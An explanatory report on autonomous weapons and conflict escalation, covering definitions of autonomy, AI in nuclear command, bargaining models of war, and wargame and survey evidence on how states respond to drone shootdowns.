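# Autonomous weapons, conflict escalation and AI in nuclear command

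## What autonomous weapons are and how conflicts escalate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because they can keep working where an enemy jams the radio links that most drones depend on, and because software reacts faster than people. Many critics object on legal and moral grounds. Another objection is that states with autonomous weapons may use force more readily, or that a machine's mistake may turn a border clash into a much larger conflict.

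Another debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. This debate is more about software that interprets warning data, advises leaders or passes on a launch order, and less about weapons that select their own targets. The two subjects are connected because a conventional war between nuclear-armed states can become nuclear. Officials and researchers use "autonomous" and "escalation" in quite different senses, so comparing the subjects requires some care with these terms.

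### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision aids

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The main proposed definitions are similar, though. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Government experts meeting under a UN treaty on conventional weapons drafted similar wording in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), adding that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand or it only damages objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the group's later wording workable and urged states not to weaken it.

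Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect an enemy radar's emissions, fly at the source and destroy it. People choose the type of target and the area, but nobody picks the particular radar. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition. Autonomy in this sense depends on whether a person selects the specific target, so it does not require modern AI.

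In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (an explosive drone that can search an area before it attacks). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the V2U "fully autonomous" in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, but they also write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. They seem to reserve "end-to-end" for a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and works out how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that and still be an autonomous weapon.

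A remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, is an uncrewed aircraft whose flight and weapons a person controls from a distance. According to Bondar and Mande, one strike by a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. Most such drones crash or drift off course if they lose the link to their operator. The broader term "uncrewed system" covers any vehicle or aircraft with nobody on board, whether a person pilots it remotely or it operates autonomously.

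A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions to a person, who then decides. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence and helps staff find targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that a decision-support system informs a human choice of target, while an autonomous weapon makes that choice unnecessary. Bondar and Mande propose that software which selects targets and directs other weapons against them should also count as an autonomous weapon. Their proposal fits the logic of the US definition. But as long as a person makes the decision, that person can refuse, even if automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contradictory evidence) makes refusal less likely.

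Official names are a poor guide to which weapons are autonomous. The Pentagon is setting up an "Autonomous Warfare Command". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes its purpose as bringing the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, but many of those drones have pilots.

### Degrees of human control

Specialists usually sort weapons by what a person does between activation and attack.

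| The person's part | Common name | US military term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Altius drone, as its maker described its use in 2023 |
| Supervises and can stop an attack | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Altius drone, as its maker markets it |
| Takes no part after activation | Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | Harpy |

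An autonomous weapon can attack without a person's approval, even if someone supervises it and can intervene. The value of that supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has, and supervisors have the least time to think during sudden or massed attacks. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend ships and bases against such attacks, provided they fire only at objects.

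It can also be unclear which targets an operator has approved. Under the US rules, an operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to argue that a person selected those tanks.

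The Altius, an American drone made by Anduril, appears twice in the table because the degree of human control depends partly on policy. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. An adversary watching an Altius approach has no obvious way to know which arrangement is in force. That uncertainty matters a good deal when the adversary has to guess whether a person decided to attack.

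### How conflicts escalate

A weapon can affect both how likely a conflict is to start and how likely an existing conflict is to grow. Writers often merge these effects, but they can work in opposite directions. A government that would not risk a pilot may send a machine, so more clashes begin. The other side may care less about shooting down or losing a machine, so fewer of those clashes spread. If uncrewed systems hypothetically doubled the number of armed incidents and halved the chance that any one of them grew into a war, the number of wars would stay the same. Judging whether a weapon leads to more wars therefore requires evidence on both effects.

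Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a limit the parties regard as important. In 1962, the American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder of 16 rungs, from "subcrisis disagreement" through shows of force, acts of violence and controlled local war to all-out war and its aftermath. The ladder is useful for ranking events by severity, but a writer for The Forge, an Australian Defence website, points out that it does not explain how a conflict gets from one rung to another.

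Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, two other Cold War theorists, argued that opponents observe limits that need not be written down, such as a border that aircraft do not cross or a rule against firing on crewed aircraft. For Smoke, an act of any size escalates a conflict if it breaks such a limit, so a single shot across a respected line can matter more than a week of shelling behind it. Smoke thought of these limits as understood by both sides. That shared understanding is often in doubt with uncrewed systems, because states have had little time to develop common expectations about what it means to shoot at a machine or be shot at by one.

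Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, as when a state moves from shooting down drones to bombing airbases. Horizontal escalation widens it by bringing in new places, new participants or new kinds of operation such as cyberattacks.

Researchers also sort escalation by intention, which is more useful for studying autonomous weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. In February 2018, for example, an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace and Israel shot it down. Israeli leaders judged that this alone would not deter further flights, so they knowingly raised the stakes by striking the Syrian airbase it had flown from. The exchange then became harder to control. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel attacked air defences and positions near Damascus, and the fighting stopped only after Russia intervened.

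Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts cited by The Forge believe Iranian leaders expected that destroying an aircraft with no crew would change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and approved cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

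Accidental escalation starts with an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with an automated air-defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran's leaders treated the attack as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The case shows that a mistaken attack can look deliberate, but it is weaker evidence that accidents cause wars, since no war between Iran and the United States followed and Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month.

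None of these incidents involved an autonomous weapon, and such weapons are a little hard to classify under this scheme. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. If a software fault makes one of them fire on a ship outside that distance, the escalation is accidental. If the software works but the approaching captain never understood where the limit was, the vessel fires as its owners intended and starts a fight they had expected the warning to prevent. That is closer to inadvertent escalation, and preventing it would require a clearer warning, since more reliable software would not help.

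### Strategic stability and nuclear command

Between nuclear-armed states, the most important limit is the one before nuclear use. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. War is still possible, but Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

Stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its submarines or mobile missile launchers to survive can wait when a warning is unclear, while one that fears losing them has a reason to fire early. The mere possibility of a counterforce attack, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, is therefore destabilising, even if the weapons used would be conventional. Vladislav Chernavskikh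 and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that autonomy in conventional weapons could weaken stability in this way.

Nuclear command works as a chain with five basic links:

1. **Detect.** Satellites and radars pick up what may be missile launches.
2. **Assess.** Officers judge whether the warning is real. People at this link have caught false alarms.
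3. **Decide.** A national leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States this is the president.
4. **Order.** The decision travels to the forces. In the American Emergency Action Message system, as Horowitz describes it, a person had to start the process, after which machines carried the order to commanders in the field.
5. **Launch.** The forces that control the weapons carry out the order.

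Parts of this chain have run automatically since the 1960s. The effect of an error depends on where it enters. Officers assess a false detection and a leader decides whether to act on it, but far fewer people are in a position to stop a false order. Time also matters, especially for a state with a launch-on-warning posture, which plans to fire on warning of an attack, before the missiles land, so all five links must work within minutes.

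The Harpy, an autonomous weapon, detects a radar, matches it to its instructions and attacks, all within one airframe. Nuclear command, by contrast, spreads the equivalent steps across several institutions, and most proposals for AI in NC3 would use software for one step and leave people at the others. One exception is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

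### From drones to autonomous weapons

Much of the research on uncrewed systems and escalation concerns remotely piloted drones, because states have used them far more than autonomous weapons. Findings about how leaders behave when no pilot is at risk probably apply to both, since neither a remotely piloted drone nor an autonomous aircraft carries a crew. Findings that depend on human control are less likely to carry over. A person decides whether a remotely piloted drone fires, and can hold back or turn it around. When an autonomous weapon fires, the other side may be unable to tell whether it was ordered to or malfunctioned. Sacks adds that the weapon's own users may struggle to predict what it will do in conditions its testing did not cover. Even a long record of drone shootdowns without escalation would reveal little about what would happen if two autonomous fleets met at sea and their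 weapons reacted to each other before any commander understood the situation.

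## Whether cheaper force makes war easier to start

Heavy losses among a country's own soldiers can turn voters and troops against a war. Weapons that replace soldiers reduce these losses. If fear of casualties has been holding a government back, it may then use force in disputes that it would otherwise have negotiated over or left alone.

Writers made this argument about remotely piloted drones before they applied it to autonomous weapons. Philosopher John Kaag and political scientist Sarah Kreps called their 2012 essay *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, after the economists' term for the way people take bigger risks when somebody else bears the losses. They had some reason to worry. The United States carried out about 50 counterterrorism drone strikes from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014, according to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar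 finds*. President Obama later warned that a president with such an arsenal could wage perpetual wars, many of them covert, without democratic debate. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) cite both that warning and the view of former defence secretary Leon Panetta, who thought that calling the campaign a "drone program" was like calling the First World War a machine-gun program. The strike figures cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how many of the strikes the United States would have carried out with crewed aircraft. The main targets were also in places without air defences that could threaten a slow drone.

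In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler and colleagues extend the argument to autonomous weapons. They think the deaths of an aggressor's own soldiers make endless war politically unfeasible, and they expect more frequent wars as machines replace those soldiers. They also think this would damage global stability even if the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Autonomy arguably makes the problem worse, since a remotely piloted drone still needs a crew and an autonomous weapon may not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports military AI and wants the Pentagon to produce and experiment faster, but it also warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could lower the threshold for conflict.

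### How the cost of war affects bargaining

Scholars usually analyse such claims using a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division of whatever they are fighting over should leave both better off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces arms control to the same idea, which it takes from Thomas Schelling. An explanation of war therefore has to show why governments sometimes fail to find such a bargain.

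Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.2 in the same units. A can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from war, so it prefers any peaceful share above 0.4. B can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives A less than 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 to war. The width of this range always equals the two sides' combined costs.

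Suppose autonomous weapons cut A's cost to 0.05. A can then expect 0.55 from war, and the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.8. If A holds half the territory, it would now rather fight than keep that share, which it used to accept. But B would do better to hand over another tenth than to fight, because it would keep 0.4, twice what it could expect from war. On these assumptions, cheaper force gets A a larger share without fighting. The political scientist Amy Zegart expects roughly the same of armed drones. In Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she argues that they make threats cheap and highly credible, so a state may coerce an opponent without striking.

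The effect depends on whose costs fall:

| Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

If only B acquires the cheaper weapons, an even split is still acceptable to both sides, and A has less to gain from threats. A narrower bargaining range does not by itself cause war, since a peaceful bargain exists in every row of the table. Fearon's two main explanations for why states fail to reach one are private information and an inability to commit.

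Private information matters when B cannot tell whether A's new weapons have cut its costs to 0.05 or left them at 0.2. Suppose A holds 0.5 and demands 0.6. If B concedes, it keeps 0.4. If B refuses, a high-cost A backs down, because war would bring it only 0.4, and B keeps 0.5. A low-cost A attacks, leaving B with an expected 0.2. B does better on average by refusing if it puts the chance of facing a low-cost A below one in three. If it refuses and A turns out to be low-cost, the two fight a war even though both would have preferred the 0.6 bargain.

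A cannot solve this by announcing how good its weapons are, because a high-cost A would make the same claim. The quality of autonomous weapons is probably harder to prove than that of tanks or ships, because much of it lies in software that an opponent cannot see by satellite, and demonstrating it could help the opponent find a defence.

Uncrewed systems can also reduce uncertainty. Horowitz and colleagues argue that surveillance drones could steady some border disputes, especially between rivals without expensive satellites and spy planes. Each side can watch the other in real time without risking a crew, and an attacker who depends on surprise may give up if the other side is likely to see the attack coming. The argument concerns remotely piloted drones with cameras, and it is persuasive about troop movements. Cameras would reveal much less about how much a war would cost A, which is the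 uncertainty in the example. CISAC reports that the three scholars also expect drones to lower the barriers to using force within a state's own territory and in undefended airspace.

The commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. Suppose B will soon field weapons that cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. B can promise to respect A's share, but once it is stronger it will concede at most 0.5 (A's new 0.3 chance plus B's war cost of 0.2). If war costs A 0.2, fighting now is worth 0.4 to A, so it should wait. If war costs A 0.05, fighting now is worth 0.55, and A attacks unless B can offer enough in the meantime to make up for the later loss. In general, A has a motive for preventive war when the expected drop in its chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

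That condition shows why it is dangerous for both sides to have cheap weapons. If each side's cost falls to 0.05, combined costs drop from 0.4 to 0.1, and a shift of little more than a tenth in the odds can make A want to attack first. B also becomes more willing to gamble that A is bluffing. It can now expect 0.35 from war, so it refuses A's demand for 0.6 unless it thinks the chance that A is low-cost is above two in three. More disputes between the two states could therefore end in war, although each war would do them less damage.

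RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, comes closest to a formal analysis of autonomous weapons along these lines. In its game-theoretic model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of war or raising the political benefits of fighting. These effects are not guaranteed, and each would only slightly increase the incentive to attack. The dissertation advises the United States to improve its own chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, because a promise to defend another country is more credible when it is easy to keep.

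### Whether such a war would really be cheap

In their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND consider whether AI could make the barriers to aggression *appear* lower. They think neither this nor the other five pathways they examine is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further restraint. On this view, the lower barriers are largely an illusion, because an attacker that sends machines in place of soldiers still exposes its cities, ports and trade to retaliation.

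A state that starts a war with autonomous weapons may still need soldiers. In the 1950s the American general Matthew Ridgway warned against relying on air and naval power as a cheap way to win wars. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) applies his warning to uncrewed systems, arguing that only large numbers of foot soldiers can control the ground. Kirichenko (2025) writes that people remain crucial for logistics and final judgment even in Ukraine, where drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties.

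Other RAND research makes cheap war look more plausible. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a calculation in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 autonomous fighter jets that are each nine times as effective. The result follows from Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500. A state that can build expendable machines in bulk might therefore save money as well as lives. However, its rivals can reach the same conclusion, and both sides may spend the savings on larger fleets.

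If cheap war is an illusion, that would protect against war only if leaders recognized it in advance. Leaders decide whether to attack based on the losses and expense they expect, so a government that wrongly expects an easy victory is just as likely to attack as one that is right. Mueller makes a closely related point about artificial general intelligence in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do.

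Nuclear weapons limit the argument more firmly. Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state with massive AI-driven advantages in conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because no saving on the battlefield would offset the danger of nuclear retaliation. So cheaper force should matter most against states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may still clash over those states, as they do in the dissertation's model.

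### Public support for wars fought by machines

The political argument depends on the public backing a war more readily if machines do the fighting. The RAND dissertation tested this in Russia and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is direct evidence against the claim, but it comes from one scenario in one country, and Russians may be guarded with pollsters on this subject.

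A government may also care about casualties when its public does not. The Russian military wants uncrewed systems to replace soldiers rather than just support them, in order to reduce both its losses and its dependence on manpower, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. Generals who are short of recruits have reason to value such weapons regardless of public opinion.

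Two international surveys asked about AI weapons themselves. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes one of them, an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three co-authors ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting risk affected support in much the same way in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Many people's objections thus seem to depend on how well the weapon works, so a government might face less resistance if it convinced its public that its weapons rarely made mistakes.

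*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, the United States and several European states. The survey covered six uses of military AI that varied in lethality and autonomy. Support fell as either increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Believing that AI is beneficial best predicted support across the six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mostly for fully autonomous lethal force. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

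These results suggest that a government would lose some public support by using autonomous weapons, which might partly offset the benefit of sparing soldiers. But neither survey measured how willing people were to go to war. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may still prefer them to sending a son or daughter to war, and a government in a crisis would probably present the choice that way.

### Drone ownership and international crises

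If cheaper force made war easier to start, states might get into more crises after they acquired drones. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, looked for this pattern among small states between 2000 and 2020. It compared pairs of states year by year, recording whether they were in an international crisis, violent or not. The drones were mostly remotely piloted.

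Hung found no significant relationship between drone possession and the probability of a crisis. In the simplest model, drone possession was associated with an increase of 0.7 percentage points, from a base of about 3.8%. After Hung controlled for national power, wealth, type of government and alliances, the estimate was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +5.4 points. That interval is compatible with drones preventing nearly all such crises or more than doubling them.

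The design also has deeper problems. Hung counts a state as having drones only once it has used one in an armed conflict, so a state whose drones deterred conflict from the start would count as having none. States with territorial disputes or terrorist threats are also more likely to seek drones, which could make drones look more dangerous than they are. Hung's alliance data ends in 2012, before most small states had armed drones, and the sample shrinks from 3,182 observations to 1,560 once the controls are added. Hung suggests that drones may embolden some small states and protect others, with the two effects cancelling out, which is possible but cannot be shown with this data.

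Even a better-designed study would have few cases to work with. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive?*, by Schwartz and colleagues, examined all eighteen countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. It found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism, but it did not measure war between states. Counting crises also leaves out how far each one escalated, and in wargames with military personnel, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

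Cheap weapons may make it easier to start a war, more so for rebels than for states. A rebel group needs both a motive and enough firepower to take on a government, and commercial drones supply some of that firepower. An analysis in Lawfare argues that drones could therefore make civil wars more common, and also longer and deadlier because quick government victories become less likely. In contested regions where an insurgency has gone quiet, renewed rebellion may be the more immediate danger.

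### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Frozen conflicts, in which the fighting has stopped without a settlement, are a good place to look for the effect of cheaper force, because one side often wants territory back but is deterred by the lives and money a war would take. Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders but had a largely Armenian population. Armenian forces won control of it in a war that ended with a ceasefire in 1994, and skirmishes continued for 26 years. In late September 2020 Azerbaijan launched an offensive. The war lasted six weeks and killed about 7,000 people, and Azerbaijan recovered much of the land it had lost. Its Turkish TB2 drones, which crews flew remotely, and its Israeli loitering munitions destroyed large numbers of Armenian tanks, guns and air-defence systems.

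About 2,900 of the dead were Azerbaijani soldiers, a heavy loss for a country of some ten million people, and infantry had to fight through the mountains to take the town of Shusha. This hardly fits the idea of a war without risk to one's own side. Drones probably mattered more because they improved Azerbaijan's chance of winning than because they protected its soldiers. In the bargaining model, raising A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 while its costs stay at 0.2 raises the least it will accept from 0.4 to 0.6, a bigger change than in the table, where A's costs fell by three-quarters.

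Analysts disagree about how much the drones contributed to the victory. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* counts Nagorno-Karabakh among four recent wars in which armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive role. *The drone revolution?* cites Joël Postma, who denies that they were the single decisive factor because drones cannot hold territory. Neither view explains why Azerbaijan attacked when it did. The two sides had already fought for four days in April 2016, before Azerbaijan had any TB2s, and they clashed again in July 2020. Peace talks had stalled, oil revenue had paid for years of rearmament, and Turkey strongly supported Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan might therefore have attacked even without the drones, though perhaps later or with less ambitious aims.

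The war also undermines some hopeful expectations about drones. Both sides had flown surveillance drones along the front for years without preventing the offensive. Horowitz and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that air defences would keep the drones of that time from mattering much between states, though they allowed that the technology might change quickly. Armenia's ageing air defences could not stop Azerbaijan's drones. The case makes it plausible that drones can help persuade a government to reopen a conflict when it already wants the territory and its opponent's air defences are weak. It is weak evidence of a general tendency, because writers on drones picked this war for how well the drones performed, and conflicts that stayed frozen after one side bought drones have received far less study.

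## What happens when a drone is shot down instead of a crewed aircraft

Drones could cause more clashes between states without causing more wars, if clashes over drones are less likely to escalate than clashes over crewed aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former US Air Force officer, has developed this argument in the most detail and calls it "remote-controlled restraint". His evidence, like nearly all the evidence on shootdowns, concerns remotely piloted drones.

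### Why a lost drone may provoke less retaliation

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) expects a state to respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The state has less need to weaken the forces that fired, because losing another drone would matter little. Its leaders are also likely to be less angry, and anger makes people take more risks to get revenge. Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders send drones on missions they would think too dangerous for a crew, but he argues that whether an incident escalates depends largely on how the state responds to the loss.

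Governments can also ignore or disown a lost drone more easily than a dead or captured pilot. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because the Soviets would have been embarrassed to admit that it had entered Soviet airspace. That is debatable, since Khrushchev announced the shootdown before revealing that he had the pilot. It is more plausible that the Americans would have kept quiet about losing a drone.

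### Seven wargames and a survey of officers

For *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested the theory in autumn 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them at random into seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, disputes a resource-rich border region with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and most of the wreckage lands on Katunian-controlled ground. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

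None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher state of alert and a show of force. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Seven games are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put those three in the crewed games only one time in 35.

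The discussions were also very different. Players who had lost a drone joked about where to bury the survivors and about sending Katunia a bill. An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Still, both groups mostly discussed how to deter the next attack without starting a war. One team that had lost a crew debated whether to move forces into position, hit a single missile site or destroy a whole company of them, and chose the single site.

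The players who lost a drone worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One team planned to escort later drone flights with fighter jets and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. That plan would put pilots back in danger and make restraint harder after another loss. The games are therefore better evidence of restraint after a first shootdown than after a third or fourth.

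The crewed scenario also involved four deaths, so the games alone cannot show whether players were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident, varying whether the pilot died, was a prisoner or came home safely. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

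Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that players face no real consequences and that civilian leaders, who usually make such decisions, may care more about public opinion than officers do. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their plans. The aircraft was in an ally's airspace, so the Americans were plainly in the right, whereas in a contested region each side may believe the other's aircraft was trespassing.

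### What experts and the public would approve

The players in these games started making decisions after the shootdown. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also covered the decisions that come before one. Respondents read about a territorial dispute, which involved drones for half of them and crewed aircraft for the other half. They said whether they approved of sending aircraft that had a 50% chance of being lost, and of shooting down aircraft the other side had sent. They also said whether they would approve of shooting down the opponent's next military aircraft, crewed or not, after losing one of their own.

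The sample included 656 people with an interest in security, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and 259 members of the American public recruited online. The expert figures below come from AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, which does not say which group they describe, but they fit CNAS's description of its experts.

| Approved of | Experts, drone | Experts, crewed | US public, drone | US public, crewed |
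|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft | almost 70% | 38% | almost 52% | probably about 10% |
| Shooting down the other side's | 71% | 58% | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliating for a loss | 23% | 67% | 23% | 64% |

CNAS writes that public support for sending aircraft "dropped by 10 percent" if they had crews. But it also describes this drop as much bigger than the 27-point gap on shooting aircraft down, which makes sense only if support dropped *to* about 10%.

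Both groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, more willing to shoot them down, and far less willing to retaliate for losing one, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, which has a long-running dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir, and their answers fit the theory less well. They too were more willing to send drones, but the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to their support for shooting it down or retaliating. They were also much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. One explanation CNAS suggests is that Indians may be more used to cross-border violence. If so, people in contested regions, where restraint matters most, may be the least likely to show it when a drone is shot down.

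Across the samples, people who had served in the military were also more likely than others to favour retaliation for a lost drone, though no more likely to favour it for a lost crew. This doesn't contradict the wargames, but it suggests that military people may see less difference between the two losses than civilians do.

### More incidents, each less likely to escalate

The expected number of escalations is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates.

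| Incidents | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crewed | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| 30 uncrewed | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 60 uncrewed | 2% | 1.2 | 70% |

In this example each drone incident is five times less likely to escalate, so drones reduce escalation only if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents. The break-even point is 50. (The last column assumes that incidents do not affect each other, which is generous, since each one may make the next more dangerous.)

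Treating approval rates in the CNAS survey as probabilities gives a crude comparison of how much escalation drones and crewed aircraft might produce. For the experts, multiplying the rates for sending, shooting down and retaliating gives 0.70 × 0.71 × 0.23 = 0.11 for drones and 0.38 × 0.58 × 0.67 = 0.15 for crewed aircraft, so drones would produce about a quarter less escalation. For the American public, the products are roughly 0.09 for drones and 0.03 for crewed aircraft, so drones would produce about three times as much. The two groups' results differ mainly because so few members of the public would send a crewed aircraft. Approving of an action is not the same as carrying it out, so neither ratio is a forecast, but they show that overall escalation can rise even when a shootdown is much less likely to lead to retaliation.

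The calculation also assumes, as Lin-Greenberg's theory does, that drones replace crewed aircraft, but they are often used in addition to them. According to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, American surveillance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed surveillance aircraft stayed roughly constant. If the 30 drone incidents in the example were added to the ten crewed ones, the expected number of escalations would be 1.6.

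Incidents can multiply because both sides take more risks when no crew can die. The owner sends drones into more dangerous places, and the opponent is more willing to attack them. This is the same moral hazard raised in arguments about starting wars, except that here it affects both sides. CSIS discussed possible incidents with former American officials and drone operators, who largely agreed that a naval commander would be more likely to fire on an approaching drone than on a crewed aircraft. Part of the reason is that a drone is hard to warn off, since its distant pilot may not notice a show of force or may not feel threatened by it.

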